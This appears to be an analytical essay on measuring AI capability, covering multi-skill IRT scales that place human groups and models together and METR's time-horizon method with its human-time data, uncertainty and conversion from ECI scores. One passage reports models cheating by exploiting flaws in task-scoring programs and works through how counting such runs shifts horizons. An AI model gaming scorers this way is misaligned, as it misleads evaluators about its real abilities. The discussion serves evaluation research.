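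A single scale can't fit the scores of skilled generalists, meaning able people working outside their own field, on both ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond. They scored 98% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to an ECI of about 164 on Epoch AI's curve and would place them among the strongest AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, they scored 22%, slightly worse than random guessing. That score would place them among the weakest models.

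For its single-scale version, the Lab dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. This removes much of the conflict, but also the tests on which people do best compared with AI. Any human group's position on that scale therefore comes mostly from tests that favour the models, which weakens any claim that a model has passed the group.

### Four skills instead of one

The Lab's main version gives every model and human group four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a guessing rate c, and four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much each skill counts. The expected score is

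P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Suppose a group of people has an ability of 3 in puzzles and −2 in science, while an AI model has 0 in puzzles and 3 in science. A puzzle benchmark has a difficulty of 0, no guessing, and a weight of 1 on puzzle ability and 0 on everything else. The people should score 95% on it and the model 50%. On a science benchmark with the same settings, but with the weight on science ability, the people should score 12% and the model 95%. A scale with only one ability per test-taker could not produce both results.

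Because the formula adds the skills together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is unrealistic for a task that requires both, such as a chemistry project that also involves programming. The Lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

The model has many unknowns and little data to estimate them. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks have scores, and the average test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of skills. The Lab therefore added two assumptions. One ranks some of the human groups, so that domain experts, for example, are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill. The other is that each new release in a family of AI models is likely to improve on the last, although the data can outweigh this assumption.

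With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four skills, which the Lab named after the benchmarks that depend on them most. Six runs placed the human groups in the same positions, but the other four produced another solution that fits the scores equally well.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in six runs | Best AI models in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts | Below average people |
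| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine groups | Almost unchanged |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing all nine groups |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but untested | Below people, but untested |

The human lead in the last row is an artefact of missing data. The benchmarks that define this skill most clearly have results only for models from mid-2024 or earlier, many of which already scored around 90%. The frontier models' positions therefore come from the assumption about model families.

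The agentic row, which covers long tasks such as repairing software, is the most worrying because the two solutions lead to very different conclusions. In one, the best models had only just reached the level of skilled generalists in August 2026, and the Lab projected that they would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. In the other, they were about to overtake everyone. Majority agreement among the runs doesn't show which solution is right, since the runs all use the same data and both solutions fit it equally well. More human results on long tasks would help, because the groups' positions on this skill depend on only a handful of measurements.

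The evidence for more than one skill is much stronger. In the Lab's test on scores left out of the fit, the four-skill version predicted better than the single scale by about 1,000 on a logarithmic measure, with a standard error of 33. The single scale here had to fit all the benchmarks, including those that people find easy. The result is therefore a good reason not to put people and AI models on one scale, but it doesn't show that one scale works equally badly for AI models alone.

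### Which experts, and at what

The evidence for "above the expert level" is strongest for scientific knowledge. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, people with PhDs in the field scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%. On GPQA Diamond, experts answering questions in their own field scored 81%, while the best model scored 95%. The Lab cautions that these tests mainly measure breadth of recall and are less informative about the ability to do research.

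The "domain expert" in this comparison is a composite: chemists answered the chemistry questions and biologists answered the biology questions. Each group would probably do much worse on the other's questions, since skilled generalists scored only 22% on GPQA Diamond. A model that beats the composite knows more than specialists in each of several fields, which no individual person does. This comparison is useful to someone who needs answers across many subjects, but a company that employs one chemist needs only the chemistry result.

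The label "domain expert" also covers people with very different qualifications. On BioLP-bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the domain experts had a bachelor's degree and laboratory experience, and scored 38%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the domain expert was a university student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 90%. The skilled generalist on the same test was a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics, and scored 40%. Each of these two MATH scores comes from one person, so the 50-point gap could be quite different for another pair.

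A committee's score depends on how researchers combine its members' answers. Average people solved 60% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, while the human panel scored almost 100%. If each of nine people had an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would solve it 99.6% of the time. A panel that gets credit whenever two members solve a puzzle can therefore score nearly 100% without any member being better than average. For two other benchmarks, on finance and law, the committee's score of 80% is the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

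The claim that experts are still ahead of AI in fluid intelligence has little direct support, because the Lab's human data contain no expert results on ARC-AGI or ARC-AGI-2. Their position on the scale comes largely from the assumption that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, but a doctorate in chemistry doesn't obviously make someone better at visual puzzles.

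## Anchoring a scale to human completion times

Human completion times can also give a scale meaning, without placing people on it as test-takers. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, which it calls the model's time horizon. A five-hour horizon is easier to grasp than an ECI of 150 because almost anyone can picture a five-hour task. But METR derives the horizon from the same kind of curve as an item map, and the result depends on the success rate, people and tasks it chooses.

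### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 were software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours, seven were machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each, and 66 were single steps that take seconds. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes 3 seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

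Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity made over 800 attempts at these tasks, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a pass or a failure. For each model they fitted the curve

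P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the task's length, β is the slope and h is the horizon, the length at which P is 50%.

This is the logistic formula of item response theory (IRT), with log₂ h as the model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on human times instead of the models' results, so it can place a task on the scale before any model has attempted it. METR also fits a slope for each model instead of each item. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites a precedent in the Lexile Framework for reading, which also ties an IRT ability to a quantity outside the test.

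### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50%, 65% and 80%

Solving the formula for the length at which a model succeeds with probability p gives

log₂ t = log₂ h − (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p))

Choosing the success probability p is like choosing a response probability (RP) criterion, except that raising p shortens the model's time horizon and leaves the tasks at their human completion times.

On the original tasks, METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These lengths are log₂(289/27), or 3.42, doublings apart. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.386, at 80%, so they fall by 1.386/3.42, or 0.405, with each doubling of task length. At a 65% criterion the log-odds are ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.619, which puts the 65% horizon 0.619/0.405, or 1.53, doublings below 289 minutes, at about 100 minutes.

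| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | 65% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

A report could truthfully give Opus 4.5 a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success or half an hour at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the factor is almost 11 because its success curve is unusually flat. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, which implies a factor of about five.

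Some of the flatness may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which fits a separate slope for each model, with a version that gives all models the same slope. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. It also makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model, so the ranking of models doesn't depend on which success rate is used.

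Many users would want far more than 80% reliability. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, but this figure is not trustworthy. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and longer ones, which a single smooth curve cannot fit. METR explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length.

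### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

A model with a five-hour horizon still fails some shorter tasks. Opus 4.5 should fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, with the failures concentrated on some of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating a single two-hour task therefore can't assume that a second attempt will succeed where the first failed.

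The horizon measures human completion time, not how long the model works. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense is one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or many copies of a model could do them in parallel.

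Replacing five hours of an employee's work is harder still, because employees know their projects. METR compares its test-takers to new hires or freelancers, who start with little or no context. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than the code's maintainers did. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a task at Opus 4.5's horizon would take someone who knew the code between 16 and 58 minutes. The ratios are rough because they come from a few tasks at one organisation, but familiarity with a project probably saves time almost everywhere.

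The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to differences that METR itself acknowledges: a program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features of this kind and found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. METR later found that models do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

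Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. This is a reasonable warning about the absolute values, but the trend has more support. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks. They also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, though the horizon doubled there in around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The speed therefore depends on the tasks, even within software.

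METR has since added tasks that require more judgement, and published the results in November 2026 in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks could have a human completion time, but a model may fail them because of poor judgement, which a time horizon on programming tasks does not measure.

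Outside software, human time may not be a good measure of difficulty. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects the premise that the time an expert needs shows how hard a problem is for an AI model. METR partly conceded the point when it compared domains, because it left out any benchmark on which more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still fail 27% of one-hour tasks, so the length of a task would say little about whether the model could do it. Leaving out such benchmarks is sensible, but it limits the comparison to fields where human time works as a measure. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

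A model's horizon also depends on how it is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its reasoning before answering, and roughly estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were different from METR's, so the two kinds of horizon should not appear on the same chart.

### Whose times METR uses

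METR's first paper had measured human times for 148 of 169 tasks and researchers' estimates for the other 21. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of these, or about 66, use an expert's value because METR had no valid measurements. The estimated times are concentrated among the longest tasks:

| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
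| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number with measured human times fell by one. The human times at the top of the scale, where readers most want to know what models can do, are therefore mostly estimates.

The measured times typically come from only about four human attempts per task, and many attempts failed. On the longer tasks in the first paper, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and only those count towards a task's length. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up after 8. The task's length is the geometric mean of the three successful times, 2.9 hours. If the fourth person had finished just after 8 hours, it would be 3.7 hours.

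In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if METR had hired people twice as fast, every task and every horizon would be half as long, but the horizon would still double at the same rate.

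An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would not cancel out in this way. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the horizon has grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Witkin objects that METR's test-takers are a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This is evidence that they are competent, but not that they are representative. A "two-hour task" is one that this group finishes in two hours, and an average programmer might need much longer.

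### Near the top of the scale

METR's estimates become much less certain when a model passes most of the tasks, because few are hard enough to show where its success rate falls below 50%. On the original tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 2 to 21 hours). With the additional long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate rose to 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

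Changing the tasks also moved models with shorter horizons:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. In March 2026 it also corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its estimates.

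Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. An unusually easy set of long tasks would raise the estimates for all models together, so much of the error cancels when comparing models. But the revision shows that some of the error remains, because a new set of tasks can affect weak and strong models differently.

Another choice is how to score cheating, in which a model passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which people review before METR settles their scores. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three values, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust.

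The way evaluators count cheating can change a model's horizon considerably. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, with 30 honest successes, 40 failures and 30 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. With the slope of Opus 4.5, the corresponding horizons are 1.9, 4.9 and 16 hours. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to delegate work, but it may understate what the model could do if it attempted the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success may overstate the model's skill.

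### Exponential horizons or steady gains

METR's trend is usually described as exponential, because the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end. In the formula, though, a model's ability is log₂ h, so each doubling of the horizon adds 1 point, and the same test results show steady growth in ability. For example, if ability rises by 3 points a year, a horizon of 1 hour grows to 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two.

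The steady version is arguably the better description of capability. Research on test questions finds that people's response times are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that a more able person takes some fraction of the time a less able one needs. A fluent speaker might translate a letter in ten minutes, while a beginner with a dictionary takes five hours. The beginner takes 30 times as long, but few people would say the speaker is 30 times as good at the language. METR's maintainers and contractors differed by similar factors on the same repairs.

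If human completion time grows exponentially with task difficulty, then models' time horizons will grow exponentially even if the difficulty of the tasks they can master rises by the same small amount each month.

Treating hours as units of capability also leads to odd conclusions. In Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5, released about six months later, has a horizon of 214 minutes. On this scale, the gain of 154 minutes would be more than two and a half times all the progress in AI up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

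The counterargument is that employers pay for hours of work. A model that can complete a 20-hour task saves roughly ten times as much labour per success as one that can complete a two-hour task. It also needs less supervision, because someone has to divide a 40-hour project into only two pieces and check them, instead of 20. On this view, exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete is real growth in usefulness, whatever it implies about intelligence.

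This is a good reason to report hours, but it supports a narrower claim than "AI capability is growing exponentially". The saving depends on whether the model succeeds, how long a person needs to check the result, and whether the work resembles METR's tasks. A fourfold increase in the horizon can be worth little to a company whose projects all depend on knowledge the model lacks. The dispute also doesn't affect forecasts of when the horizon will reach a month, because a steady rise in log₂ h is an exponential rise in h.

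In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether multiplying human time by a given factor always makes tasks harder for AI models by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, as ordinary IRT does, and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in the model can lengthen it a great deal.

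This is a reason to count progress in doublings rather than hours, but it also means that some doublings are harder than others. The difficulty estimates depend on a logistic curve, as they do in the ECI, so they don't provide an independent unit of capability either. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the relationship between human time and estimated difficulty alongside the horizons, especially when METR adds longer tasks.

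### Converting ECI points into hours

The ECI and the time horizon measure many of the same models, so it is tempting to convert one into the other. Epoch AI noted that, when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. With GPT-5 as the starting point, at an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 138 minutes on the original tasks, the conversion is

h = 138 × 2^((ECI − 150)/5) minutes

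The rule works fairly well on models from that time. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the first version of GPT-4 had an ECI of 125.7, which the rule converts to 4.8 minutes, compared with the 5.4 minutes METR had measured. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 144.3, which converts to 63 minutes, compared with METR's 94. This only checks that the rule fits the data behind it, because Epoch AI derived the rule from models like these.

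METR's revised estimates change the rule considerably. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24.3 ECI points apart. On the original tasks, that gap corresponded to 4.7 doublings, or 5.2 points per doubling. In Time Horizon 1.1, it corresponds to 5.9 doublings, or 4.1 points per doubling. The table compares Epoch AI's rule with a version that uses the revised values and starts from 214 minutes for GPT-5.

| ECI | 5 points per doubling, GPT-5 at 138 min | 4.1 points per doubling, GPT-5 at 214 min |
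|---|---|---|
| 140 | 35 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 150 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 160 | 9 hours | 19 hours |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 32 hours | 89 hours |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 64 hours | 206 hours |

The two versions almost agree at 140 but differ by a factor of more than three at 174. The last two rows are also far beyond 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its measurements, so there is no reliable horizon for checking which version is closer. The use of a later ECI fit for the scores of 169 and 174 than for GPT-4's 125.7 also complicates the comparison.

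The number of ECI points per doubling may not be constant. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 ECI points a year, combined with METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024, implies only about 3.4 points per doubling. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and models, but it suggests that the number of points per doubling varies.

The conversion also assumes that a model's general score predicts its performance on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Claude models tend to score higher in software than on the general ECI, so a general score could understate their horizons. Epoch AI's software score would be a better starting point, but using it would require re-estimating the conversion rate from models that have both a software score and a METR horizon. Even then, the conversion would give only a 50% horizon, because an 80% horizon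 also depends on the model's slope, which the ECI does not include.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses evidence from OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that extrapolating METR's horizon with ECI scores greatly overstates the length of research tasks that models can complete in practice. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predicted. This shows that converting an ECI gain into hours is a poor way to predict how much of a research team's work a model can take over. OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's, however, so a model with an ECI score of 174 might still reach 64 hours on METR's kind of task.
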